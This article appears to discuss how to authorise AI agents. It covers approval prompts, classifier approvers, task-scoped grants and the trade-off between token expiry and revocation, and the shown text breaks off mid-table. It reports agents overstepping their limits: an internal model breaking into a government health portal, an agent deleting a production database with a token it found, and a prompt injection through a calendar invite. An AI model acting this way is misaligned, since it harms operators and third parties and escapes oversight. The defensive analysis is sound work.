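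Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% refused when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

This is much stronger evidence of careless approval than the 97%. However, the testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own code, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it offers an automatic replacement for the prompts. The test also covers only blatant cases, while many requests are not blatant and people disagree about them. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers judged which of 125 agent actions were risky, and their agreement scored 0.52, where 0 is no better than chance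 and 1 is perfect agreement.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examined the permission decisions of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep working, and not necessarily from growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the action was approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge it. For instance, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they can't be used to estimate how often approval fails.

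Users may also supervise an agent in ways that do not appear in approval records. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than others, but also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them may have switched from judging single commands to watching the work as a whole.

Users respond quite differently to plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code shows them. They may often reject a plan because they prefer another design, so this rate doesn't measure how well they spot danger. Still, a plan gives a person something to evaluate. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format it found. A request to deploy one named version to the web shop, with a summary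 of the changes, is closer to a plan. An agent would have to make such a request perhaps once per repair.

### Approval by software

A company can let software answer the routine requests. The simplest approver is a rule that checks facts about the request. Suppose the agent asks at 14:00 to deploy a certain version of the web shop:

1. The rule looks up the bug report that the agent cites. It must be open, and a person must have created it.
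2. The rule checks the time. It allows deployments only between 09:00 and 17:00, when somebody can respond to a problem.
3. The rule checks the arguments, which are the details of the requested action. The target must be the web shop, and the version must be one that has passed its tests and that a colleague has reviewed.
4. If everything fits, the issuer provides a credential for this one deployment.

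As with an issue-tracker check at each OAuth refresh, closing the bug report makes the rule refuse the agent's next request.

Requiring a ticket is only useful if something verifies it. PIM can require a ticket number, but Microsoft describes this as an "information-only field" and does not compare it with any ticketing system, so an agent could enter any number. Google Cloud lets a company appoint a service account (an identity for software) or another agent as approver, which can look up the ticket. The check also has to reject tickets written by the requesting agent, or the agent could supply its own justification. The time window is easy to enforce but does not restrict what the agent does within it.

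Checking the arguments is the most informative of the three because it ties authority to the action itself. Older privileged-access products verify a person, then open a fixed-length session in which that person can do anything the role permits. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) instead proposes giving an agent authority for a single transaction, with a scope derived from a signed description of the action. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, and they also favour a decision at each tool call over broad trust granted in advance. They identify a major gap, the lack of limits on the combined effect of separately permitted actions. For example, a rule that approves one deployment of a reviewed version may also approve fifty. Czapiński and Wolafka address this with a rate limit and safety checks on the state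 of the system, such as refusing to stop a service that still has customer traffic.

Rules can only cover actions that somebody has foreseen, so Claude Code's auto mode gives the remaining decisions to a classifier, a language model that assesses whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. File reads and edits within the project skip this check. For most other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which Anthropic removes so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. When people request access, by contrast, the written reason is a main part of the request. An agent can produce a reason without effort, and that reason may be very persuasive, so it is weak evidence for a human approver too.

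In Anthropic's spring tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from ordinary internal use and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history. In the August experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that human testers had approved. The testers blocked only six that the classifier let through.

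However, the comparison is with people clicking through prompts, not with somebody who studies a single important request. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems, and auto mode's default rules block production deployments. For the web shop, this suggests leaving log reading and tests to rules or a classifier and sending each release to a person. Fewer requests won't be enough, since about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. The person also needs to see what the release would change, and the company can occasionally slip in a bad release to check whether anyone refuses it.

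## Grants that end with the agent's task

Just-in-time access gives an agent authority when its work calls for it, but the grant usually ends at a fixed time, so someone has to guess how long the work will take. A 60-minute token for a two-minute job leaves the agent with authority it doesn't need for 58 minutes. If the job takes three hours, the agent stalls after one hour and again after two unless its software can renew the token.

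Shorter tokens with automatic renewal reduce both errors. With five-minute tokens, the short job's token lasts three minutes longer than needed, and the long job needs 35 renewals. But automatic renewal can continue after the work is done. A task-scoped grant ends when the issuer receives a sign that the work is over. If the web shop's agent finishes its release at 13:52, its right to deploy ends then instead of at 14:30.

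An agent can also keep authority it no longer needs in the middle of a task. An agent that works for three hours may need a certain file for only ten minutes. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) gives that name to this leftover access and presents PORTICO, a system that removes it while the agent is still working.

### Access to one file until the tests pass

PORTICO is a program that sits between a coding agent's language model and its tools. It treats everything the model produces as a request, because text in a repository or a web page may have influenced the model. It decides whether to allow each request by checking a task contract, a file that somebody writes before the agent starts.

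In the paper's main example, an agent has to add an optional timeout setting to a program. The change begins in src/api.py and has to continue in src/serialization.py. The contract lets the agent edit the first file from the start and makes the second available on request. It forbids the agent from reading the packaging notes, changing the list of required packages or contacting any network host.

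1. PORTICO turns the contract into an initial envelope, the authority that the agent has throughout the task. The agent can edit src/api.py and run the relevant tests.
2. The agent tries to read the packaging notes, and PORTICO refuses.
3. The agent requests access to src/serialization.py. The contract allows this, so PORTICO makes a grant and creates a numbered handle for it, g0001:r1. The handle appears among the agent's tools at its next step.
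4. The agent reads and edits the file through the handle.
5. The tests pass. PORTICO closes the grant and removes the handle from the agent's tools, leaving only the initial envelope.
6. The agent sends g0001:r1 again. PORTICO refuses because the handle belongs to a closed grant.

PORTICO stores the record that the handle refers to, so closing the grant takes effect at the next call. The model may still have the file's name in its context, but it can't open the file with the name alone.

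Step 5 depends on a trusted closing event. PORTICO accepts the test result because it started the test program itself. It also accepts a change of phase from the software that runs the workflow, or an instruction from an authenticated person. If the model writes that the job is complete, PORTICO logs the claim as untrusted text and does not close the grant. The model also cannot reopen a closed grant by arguing that it needs one. Reopening a grant requires a new trusted event, such as a person's approval.

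### The same grants without an end

Santos-Grueiro built a second version to isolate the effect of closing grants. It starts with the same authority and makes the same grants at the same moments, but never closes them.

| | PORTICO | Grants never close |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Later reuses refused | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Forbidden stale writes carried out | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

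The first two rows come from runs in which the agent tried to reread a temporary file after the grant's purpose had ended. The third row comes from a fixed script that used a write handle once while the grant was open and once after it had closed.

The result on refusals is almost true by definition, since the two versions differ only in whether they close grants. Santos-Grueiro describes the six writes as a check that the protocol works as specified. The first row is more informative because it shows that closing grants did not reduce the number of tasks completed in this group of tests.

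The tests are also small. Santos-Grueiro treats repeated runs of one task as a check on reproducibility, not as independent evidence. He repeated the stale-handle test with a live model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, in six cases that covered file writes, changes to version-control data and connections to dummy network hosts. After the model used its handle properly, he gave it a malicious instruction to use the handle again. The result was again 0 of 6 against 6 of 6. Because he supplied the attack each time, the results can't be used to estimate how often agents misuse old authority in practice.

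Closing grants reduced task completion more on real open-source Python projects. Across 42 combinations of a contract and a model setup, the agent completed 31 tasks with PORTICO and all 42 when grants stayed open. Santos-Grueiro attributes the difference to contracts that closed a grant too early or gave no trusted way to reopen it, and to models that failed to request a new one. In a separate run of 14 contracts on such projects, the agent completed every task both with PORTICO and when grants stayed open.

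On 37 small coding tasks, each run five times, the agent succeeded in 21% of runs with only its initial envelope and in 87% when it could request grants. A fixed list of allowed tools and paths did better, at 97%, but about 8% of those runs went outside the task's scope.

PORTICO also hides authority that the agent can't currently use. This may keep the model from planning to use it, but the evidence is mixed. In one group of tests, PORTICO had to block 67 forbidden requests, compared with 84 when the model could see every option. In another group, it had to block 48, compared with 39 when every option was visible. No forbidden action got through under either design, so the protection comes from refusing forbidden requests.

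PORTICO enforces the contract even when the contract is wrong. When Santos-Grueiro altered the example contract to allow access to the packaging notes, PORTICO allowed it too. Eight templates covered all 70 test episodes, but he didn't measure how long contracts take to write or whether two people would write the same one. The guarantee also covers only calls that pass through PORTICO, so an agent with access to src/serialization.py through an unmonitored command line could reach the file without a handle.

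### Working out the scope from the request

Contracts suit tasks that recur, but an office agent may receive a different request every few minutes. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tests whether software can set the scope by reading each request. In his design, the agent receives a permission only if it passes three checks:

1. The permission must lie within a fixed ceiling for the department that the agent works for.
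2. A classifier reads the task description and must predict that the task needs the permission. Riskier permissions require more confidence.
3. The permission must not complete a dangerous combination. For instance, one rule removes web requests from an agent that can also read the database, except in a department whose work requires both.

Noyan used 600 synthetic requests from an invented company with six departments. Each had a label listing which of 15 permissions it needed. He trained RoBERTa-large, a fairly small language model with 355 million parameters, on 500 requests and tested it on the other 100. For comparison, he gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model, six examples and the same test.

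| | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks wrongly refused at least one permission | 21% | 11% |
| Tasks wrongly granted at least one permission | 23% | 42% |

Noyan prefers RoBERTa-large as a security gate, because a wrong refusal gives an attacker nothing to use. But if an agent receives 200 requests a day, about 42 will fail or go to a person for approval. Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for real deployment, fewer than 10% wrong refusals and a precision of at least 0.90, meaning that at least nine in ten grants are correct, averaged over the permissions. No setting of either model met both conditions.

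His main result is that the full system removes 84.4% of an agent's exposure, while department ceilings alone remove 27.9%. He gives each permission one, two or three points according to its risk, for a total of 31, and counts how many points each method removes. Removing a permission that the task needs counts the same as removing an unneeded one, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. At the settings that produced the 84.4%, 23% of tasks lost something they needed. The 84.4% is also measured against an agent with all 15 permissions, which no department's ceiling would allow. A fairer comparison starts with an agent that already has a ceiling, and the classifier then removes 78.3% of the remaining exposure, which is still a large reduction.

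The rules on combinations added nothing when the classifier was working. Without a working classifier, they cut the exposure of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 would never have used both permissions in the forbidden pair and were blocked only because their department's ceiling contained both. Noyan therefore suggests applying these rules when an agent tries to use the second permission, but he has not tested this.

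All 600 requests in Noyan's experiment were benign. He expects a poisoned task description to mislead the classifier, so an attacker who can add a sentence to the description may be able to obtain a wider grant. The experiment also covers only the scope of a grant. Noyan proposes starting an agent for a single task and shutting it down when the task finishes or times out, but he didn't test how reliably a system could recognise that a task had finished.

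### The credential an agent needs to ask for credentials

An agent that starts with no authority has a bootstrap problem. To request a grant, it must prove which agent it is, which normally requires a credential. If an engineer puts a permanent password in the agent's configuration file, anyone who copies it can also request grants.

The usual answer is to separate the agent's identity from its authority to act. The platform that runs the agent vouches for its identity, so nobody has to store a secret, and the issuer decides separately what the agent may do. Unmitigated Risk's *From Persistent to Ephemeral*, a blog post, describes one version based on attestation, in which hardware or a cloud platform signs evidence about the program it is running:

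1. The agent's process starts, and its software collects the signed evidence.
2. The software sends the evidence to the issuer, together with claims about the user, the session and the actions that the user has authorised. The signed evidence includes a fingerprint of these claims, so nobody can change them afterwards.
3. The issuer checks the evidence and applies a policy that translates the claims into permissions.
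4. The issuer provides a new credential for this one mission. In the post's sample policy, it lasts at most 30 minutes.

SPIFFE, whose certificates identify running programs, provides the first half of this arrangement. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards, rates SPIFFE and related IETF work as "Identity layer only; no authorization". That is a shortcoming in a complete system for agents, but it suits the bootstrap step, because an identity that can't deploy anything by itself can safely outlast a single task.

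Somebody who takes over an agent's machine can still use the agent's identity to request grants, much as somebody who steals an eligible administrator's account can activate a role. The issuer therefore has to confirm more than the identity, for example that somebody has assigned this agent an open task.

Attestation also can't detect that somebody has manipulated the model. The blog post describes a calendar invitation whose hidden instructions stayed in the memory of Google's Gemini until the user said "thanks" in an unrelated conversation. The post suggests issuing fresh credentials for every mission to contain such attacks. This would stop the agent from using the earlier mission's authority. But if the instructions are still in its memory, the agent can carry them out with the new mission's credential, so the operator has to clear or isolate the memory too.

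### Deciding what the task is

A task-scoped grant is only as narrow as its task. The blog post mentions an agent with the goal "improve system performance", which could justify access to almost anything and has no obvious end, so a grant for that goal would in effect be standing access.

*Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a procedure for defining the task. The agent's software submits a description with a goal, the resources involved and any constraints. The issuer works out the specific permissions, and a person approves them. The issuer then records the approved task, which McGuinness calls a Mission, and includes a reference to it in every token. It issues and refreshes tokens only while the Mission is active. Somebody has to approve a new Mission to widen the scope.

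A Mission lets an engineer revoke an approved task as a whole, but in the basic version it doesn't end when the task does. It can be active, revoked or expired, and only an optional extension lets it be completed. Without that extension, somebody has to revoke a finished Mission or wait for it to expire, as with any other grant. Even after a Mission is revoked, its self-contained tokens work until they expire, whereas PORTICO can stop an agent at its next call. McGuinness says that deployments whose agents take consequential actions need a further layer that checks each action. He also says that Missions add overhead without benefit when a credential lasts exactly as long as its task, such as a two-minute token for a predictable two-minute job.

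The approver also needs to know that the permissions an agent requests depend on its plan. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that has to write a report from approved records. It can process the records on the company's own computers, or it can retrieve a broader set of data and send that to an outside analysis service. Every permission in the second plan may be necessary for that plan, yet the task doesn't require it. An approver who sees only the second plan can't tell that the agent could do the task with fewer permissions. Zhou and Zhang suggest that the agent first look for an adequate plan within its existing authority and request more only if it finds none.

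Even when a task is well defined, the issuer can leave its limits out of the credential. In another of their examples, the user allows the agent to send one summary to Alice, but the credential contains only a general permission to send mail. The mail service correctly validates the credential, so it would also accept a message to Bob.

### Certifying that the task is over

The agent can't be relied on to report that its task is finished, because a misbehaving agent would not report it. Test results are better evidence, but the agent may still influence them. In PORTICO's example, the agent can't fake a pass, but it could leave the file broken so that the tests never pass and the grant stays open. The example contract also closes the grant at the end of a phase or subgoal, but it has no time limit. Even without misbehaviour, an abandoned task can leave the grant open because no success is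 recorded. A task-scoped grant therefore also needs an expiry time, which can be generous because it should rarely be needed.

A closing event can also come too soon. Suppose the web shop's deployment service reports success at 13:52, the grant closes, and customers begin to see errors at 13:55. The agent no longer has the authority to restore the previous version. The engineer could keep the grant open until ten minutes pass without errors, but the agent could then deploy other things during that time. A separate grant that allows the agent only to restore the previous version would be safer.

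If the agent misbehaves at 14:07, before the repair is finished, the grant will not have ended on its own, so the engineer has to revoke it. Until then, the grant's narrow scope limits the damage.

### One purchase, two agents

Agents can each stay within their own grants and still together exceed what the user authorised for the task. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who authorises the purchase of one item. The user's agent delegates the job to two purchasing agents and gives each a grant for one purchase. Both buy the item, so the user ends up with two even though neither agent exceeded its grant.

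A shared counter doesn't fully solve this. If both agents read the counter before either has changed it, both find one purchase remaining. The service that keeps the counter has to check the remaining quantity and reserve it in one indivisible step:

1. Agent A asks to reserve a purchase. The service finds one remaining, reduces the number to zero, and confirms.
2. Agent B asks to reserve a purchase. The service finds none and refuses.
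3. Agent A buys the item.

A single agent can also exceed the limit by retrying. If agent A's order times out, the shop may or may not have processed it, so the service must keep the purchase reserved. An ordinary program can repeat the order with the same identification number, so the shop can recognise the duplicate. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may instead revise its plan, splitting the order or switching tools, so the second attempt no longer matches the first.

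Self-contained tokens can't enforce such a limit by themselves, because a signature contains no information about what other agents have done. An issuer can avoid the shared service by dividing the limit among agents in advance, for instance by giving two agents five purchases each out of ten, but a limit of one can't be divided.

Song (2026), in *OAuth2.0 Ext. for Multi-Agent Collab*, addresses the same weakness in OAuth, where an issuer that authorises each sub-agent separately has no single place to limit the group. Song proposes that a leading agent obtain tokens for the whole group before work starts. If the group changes during the task, the leading agent obtains one token for the task and gives its sub-agents credentials tied to that token. This limits the kinds of action the group can take, but limiting how many actions it takes would still require a shared count.

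### Standards in progress

In *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025), the OpenID Foundation proposes flows in which an agent acts openly on a user's behalf. The review *AI Identity* credits the foundation with recognising that it is hard to establish who is accountable when an agent acts under a user's identity. However, it objects that the proposed flows rely on asking the user for consent through a separate channel, which can't keep up with the number of requests that autonomous agents make.

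*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) is the most advanced of the relevant IETF drafts. The working group had reached consensus on it by August 2026 and planned to submit it for approval in December. A transaction token preserves the identities of the user and the calling program, along with the context of the authorisation, as a request passes through several internal services. In the web shop, a database service could then check that a call belonged to the engineer's request for a release. Each token covers a single request within one trust domain, such as a company's own systems, so a long agent task would involve many tokens.

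*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) extends the design to chains of agents. Each time one agent hands over to another, a token service issues a replacement token with updated information about the agent and the same user identity. This helps an investigator reconstruct who acted for whom, but it doesn't include an event that ends the task.

Work on tying grants to the task itself is less advanced. *AI-Auth* (Kasselman, 2026) treats an agent's authentication separately from its authorisation and includes a section on the agent's mission. According to McGuinness, that draft leaves open how to translate a mission into permissions, and his own proposal is meant to fill this gap. His proposal is an individual draft without formal standing and expires in January 2027. It also lets each issuer decide how to derive permissions from a task, so two companies that follow it could give an agent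 different authority for the same task. *AAuth-Mission* (2026) offers another set of rules for creating missions, issuing tokens within them and managing their lifecycle.

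## How much an agent can do before its authority ends

If an agent misbehaves in the middle of a task, a task-scoped grant still works when it shouldn't, as any other grant would. The damage depends on how long the agent keeps its authority and what it can do in that time. Supporters of expiry and supporters of revocation both claim to shorten the exposure gap. Each side is right in some cases, and simple arithmetic shows which. The values in the calculations are illustrative assumptions, not measurements.

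### The gap after a decision

Suppose an agent has one token with lifetime T and can't renew it, and the engineer is equally likely to decide to end its authority at any moment in that lifetime. With expiry alone, the gap between the decision and the end of the agent's authority is the rest of the token's lifetime. The gap averages T/2 and is at most T plus the clock error ε.

Now suppose the company can also revoke the token, with a fixed delay L that is shorter than T. Either the expiry or the revocation ends the agent's authority, whichever comes first:

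1. With probability L/T, the decision falls in the last L minutes of the token's life. The token expires before the revocation arrives, after L/2 minutes on average.
2. With probability 1 − L/T, more than L minutes remain. The revocation arrives first, after L minutes.

The mean gap is therefore

(L/T)(L/2) + (1 − L/T)L = L − L²/(2T)

| Lifetime T | Revocation delay L | Mean gap, expiry alone | Mean gap, expiry and revocation |
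|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 3.75 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| 24 hours | 5 minutes | 12 hours | 5.0 minutes |

Adding revocation saves (T − L)²/(2T) on average, which is 25 minutes for the hour-long token but only 75 seconds for the ten-minute one. A company that can already revoke in five minutes saves only about a minute by cutting its token lifetime from an hour to ten minutes. These figures hold only if the revocation arrives.

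The assumption about timing is probably optimistic, because an agent's software often fetches a token just before the agent needs it. If the agent misbehaves immediately and an alarm goes off three minutes later, 57 of the token's 60 minutes remain.

### Adding the time before anybody notices

The engineer can't decide anything until someone notices a problem. The delay before that decision, D, affects expiry and revocation differently depending on why the authority is being ended.

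Suppose a thief copies a token at a random moment in its life and cannot renew it. The thief loses access within T, even if nobody discovers the theft. If the company relies on revocation alone, the thief keeps access for D + L, where D is the time it takes to discover the theft. With both expiry and revocation, the mean gap follows the formula above, with D + L in place of L. For an hour-long token and a five-minute revocation delay, discovering the theft after ten minutes reduces the mean gap from 30 minutes to about 13. If discovery takes 55 minutes or more, revocation has no effect because the token will already have expired.

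A misbehaving agent whose software renews its token automatically keeps its authority for D plus the time left on its current token, or for D + L if the company can also revoke that token.

With D = 10 days, the two cases come out as follows:

| | Expiry, T = 60 minutes | Revocation, L = 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Thief with a copied token and no renewal | 30 minutes on average, 60 at most | 10 days and 5 minutes |
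| Misbehaving agent that renews automatically | 10 days and 30 minutes on average, 10 days and 60 minutes at most | 10 days and 5 minutes |

Expiry makes the gap about 480 times shorter against the thief. Against the misbehaving agent, revocation makes it 25 minutes shorter, less than 0.2% of the total. Revocation helps much more if somebody notices the agent after two minutes, because the gap is then 7 minutes instead of the 32 with expiry. Fast revocation is therefore most useful to a company that also detects problems quickly.

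The second row also covers a thief who can get new tokens, as the Drift attackers may have been able to. An agent that has finished its task belongs in the first row if its software renews tokens only when the agent needs them, and in the second if it renews them on a schedule. A task-scoped grant can reduce D to almost zero for finished tasks.

Just-in-time access mainly reduces the chance that an agent has an active right when its credentials are stolen. If an agent has the right to deploy for two minutes in every hour, a thief who copies its credentials at a random moment has a one in thirty chance of getting a working deployment credential. The advantage is much smaller if the thief can also activate the right.

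### Fifty-four days to find an intrusion

A value of ten days for D is shorter than the typical figure for ordinary intrusions. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates breaches, publishes the median dwell time, which is how long an intruder is inside a system before being detected. According to its *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the global median rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025. Mandiant attributes the rise to a subset of intruders who stay hidden for long periods, often in network equipment that produces little monitoring data. These figures cover breaches in general, not agents misusing their authority.

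An incident in Australia shows that detection can also be slow when the intruder is an AI company's own agent. OpenAI had given an experimental internal model a research question about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model had difficulty finding the information, as Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) recounts, and took unauthorised actions to get material that was not public. It broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in parliament:

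| Australian date, 2026 | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
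| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI found the intrusion in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs, which it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The agency had not detected it either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

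The case is evidence of slow detection, but it doesn't show that expiry would have helped. According to OpenAI's email, the model had made the server carry out instructions sent through its public interface, "without a private account or password". The agent presented no credential, so there was nothing to expire or revoke. This is also a single case, from an internal run without the usual safeguards of a public model, so we can't infer from it how long detection usually takes.

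Credentials may still have mattered after the intrusion. OpenAI said in its September email that it had no evidence the model had accessed any, but according to Anews, its later apology listed credentials among what the model had accessed. If any of them worked elsewhere, the agency had no reason to replace them for 83 days. Short-lived credentials would have limited that further exposure even if nobody had found the intrusion.

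### Leaked secrets that still work after four years

People can also know about a problem and still not revoke anything. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked keys and passwords, searches public code on the hosting site GitHub. When it finds one, it automatically and immediately emails the person who published it. The company sent 2.5 million of these alerts in 2025, according to its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026).

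GitGuardian also retests old findings. Of the secrets it confirmed as working in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% in January 2026. The share still working was 66% for secrets found in 2023, 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025. If the years are comparable, about a quarter of owners disable a leaked secret fairly soon, and few of the others do so later.

GitGuardian has a commercial interest in these numbers, which cover secrets of every kind, not just those that agents use. But slow detection alone cannot easily explain them, since the secrets were public and GitGuardian runs a system to alert their owners. GitGuardian attributes them to the difficulty of replacing a key that many programs share, because a mistake may break a working service. A 90-day expiry would have disabled all the secrets from 2022 long ago, but it would also have stopped every legitimate program whose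 owner had not arranged a replacement.

Many agents depend on credentials of this kind. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that connect agents to tools. The analysis found that 88% required credentials and 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens, while only 8.5% used OAuth. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025, of which 2,117 worked when it tested them. T is effectively infinite for a static key with no expiry date, so a thief who copies one keeps access for D + L. The GitGuardian figures suggest that D can be several years.

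### From minutes to calls

Parakhin (2026) calculates in *The Bureaucracy of Speed* that an agent making v calls a second, with a token that lasts T seconds, can make up to v × T calls after the engineer has tried to end its authority. At one call a second, roughly the pace of a human user, a sixty-second token allows 60 unauthorised calls. At 100 calls a second it allows 6,000, and at 10,000 it allows 600,000.

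Parakhin, a data engineer at the identity company Okta, proposes limiting the number of uses instead:

1. The issuer gives the agent a credential that is good for 50 calls.
2. The agent has made 20 calls when the engineer revokes the grant. Nobody informs the enforcement point.
3. The agent makes its remaining 30 calls.
4. The agent has to return to the issuer for a new credential, and the issuer refuses.

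The limit on uses allows the agent at most 50 calls after the revocation, whatever its speed. In a simulation at 100 calls a second, 6,000 unauthorised calls got through with a sixty-second lifetime, 500 with revocation that took five seconds to arrive, and 50 with the limit on uses.

Parakhin's ten runs per setting gave identical totals in this comparison, so the simulation only confirms the arithmetic. The limit also applies to each credential separately, so fifty sub-agents with fifty uses each could still make 2,500 calls. If an agent can present one credential at several enforcement points, those points need to share a count. An agent that stops after 20 calls also leaves 30 for anyone who finds its credential a year later, unless the credential has an expiry date.

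More seriously, Parakhin starts counting calls only when somebody revokes the grant. Until then, a misbehaving agent can use up its 50 calls and obtain another 50 as often as it likes. At four calls a second, the rate in Deochake's test, it would make about 3.5 million calls if nobody revoked the grant for ten days. To stop it sooner, the issuer would have to refuse renewals on other grounds, such as a total budget for the task.

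### Nine seconds at PocketOS

A limit on the number of calls treats every call as equally harmful. On 24 April 2026, a single call destroyed the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the company's founder, Jer Crane, had been using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that it caused a 30-hour outage.

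Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of events from Railway, which hosted the database. The agent found a Railway token on the user's computer and used it to send a command to delete a production volume, where the data was stored. Nobody had told it to delete a database, but it had treated the deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. Railway's interface checked the token and deleted the volume at once. The company later recovered the data.

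A ten-minute lifetime would not have stopped an agent that already held a valid token, because the deletion took only nine seconds. Revocation that took a minute would also have been too slow, even if Crane had decided to revoke the token the moment the agent sent its command. To prevent the deletion, Parakhin's limit would have had to be zero. If one call can delete a database, the number of calls that follow makes little difference. Parakhin nevertheless presents an earlier case, in which a Replit coding agent deleted a production database, as an example of the calls that accumulate while a token remains valid.

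Expiry might still have helped at PocketOS. Abdelwahab describes the token as long-lived, and a ten-minute token left over from earlier work would probably have expired before the agent found it. Working credentials are common on developers' machines. When GitGuardian analysed data from a 2025 attack that had collected secrets from 6,943 machines, it found at least 3,760 different secrets that still worked. Each appeared in about eight places on the same machine. Short lifetimes reduce the number of working credentials an agent can find, but they don't limit what it can do in the first seconds after finding one.

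How much harm an earlier expiry prevents depends on the action. Suppose a thief uses an agent's token to copy 100,000 customer records at four a second, which takes almost seven hours. If the token lasts an hour and has 30 minutes left, the thief can copy only 7,200 records, and halving the remaining time would halve that number. With a deletion, the first call does almost all the harm, so an earlier expiry helps only if it comes before that call.

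Suppose a misbehaving agent sends destructive commands at random, once an hour on average. The chance that it sends at least one in a gap of g hours is 1 − e^(−g). This is 39% for a gap of 30 minutes and 8% for a gap of 4.8 minutes, so fast revocation prevents most of the damage. If the agent sends one a minute on average, the chance is over 99% even in the shorter gap. If nobody notices for ten days, the chance is practically 100% at either rate, however fast the revocation is.

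### Limiting the act itself

When the worst action takes only seconds, the remaining defences are to narrow the agent's scope or to check the action itself. The token the agent found gave access to everything in the user's account, but Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace and tokens for a single project, which users could limit to one environment. A token limited to staging would not have let the agent delete the production volume, however long the token lasted. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make it obvious which type to choose.

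In response, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announces that deletions requested through the programming interface are now reversible for 48 hours, as deletions through the website already were. The delay doesn't depend on the credential or on anyone having noticed the agent. It also makes detection and revocation useful again, because people now have two days to act instead of nine seconds. The owner of a live shop would notice a missing database well within that time, though perhaps not a missing archive. The same token must not be able to shorten the delay, or the agent could do that too.

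Neither method covers every action. An agent that has to deploy to production needs production access, and a company can't hold a message to a customer for 48 hours to see whether someone objects. For actions like these, the company has to check each request before it takes effect, for example by limiting releases to reviewed versions.

### Measurements that would settle the question

To choose between expiry and revocation for its own agents, a company needs the distributions of three quantities.

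- **Detection time.** The Mandiant median and the Medicare case suggest days or weeks, but a company should measure thefts and misbehaving agents separately, because expiry helps so much more with one than the other. It could plant a decoy token in an agent's configuration file, use it from outside, and time how long the security team takes to react.
- **Revocation delay.** ERNW's tests of Microsoft's services timed successful revocations but didn't establish how often one never arrives. A company can revoke test grants regularly and keep calling each enforcement point until it refuses.
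- **Harmful actions per minute.** Deochake's four calls a second describe ordinary tool use. The more useful figure is how long a misbehaving agent takes to reach its first irreversible action, which a company could estimate from incident logs or from tests on a copy of its systems.

Average response times can hide the cases that matter most. A security team that usually reacts within minutes may take two days over a holiday weekend, while an agent running overnight keeps working.

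## What renewal and revocation cost to run, and how each fails

An agent that works through a three-day weekend renews an hour-long token 72 times and a one-minute token 4,320 times. Each renewal adds a little load and can fail. A company that relies on revocation may never need to send a message withdrawing that agent's authority, but if it does, revocation fails unless the message arrives.

### Requests per second

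Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, each agent renews its token once per token lifetime, and the renewals are spread evenly over time. In the last row, the enforcement points instead check every call with the issuer, and each agent makes one call per second.

| Method | Requests to the issuer per second |
|---|---|
| Renewal, T = 60 minutes | 2.8 |
| Renewal, T = 10 minutes | 17 |
| Renewal, T = 1 minute | 167 |
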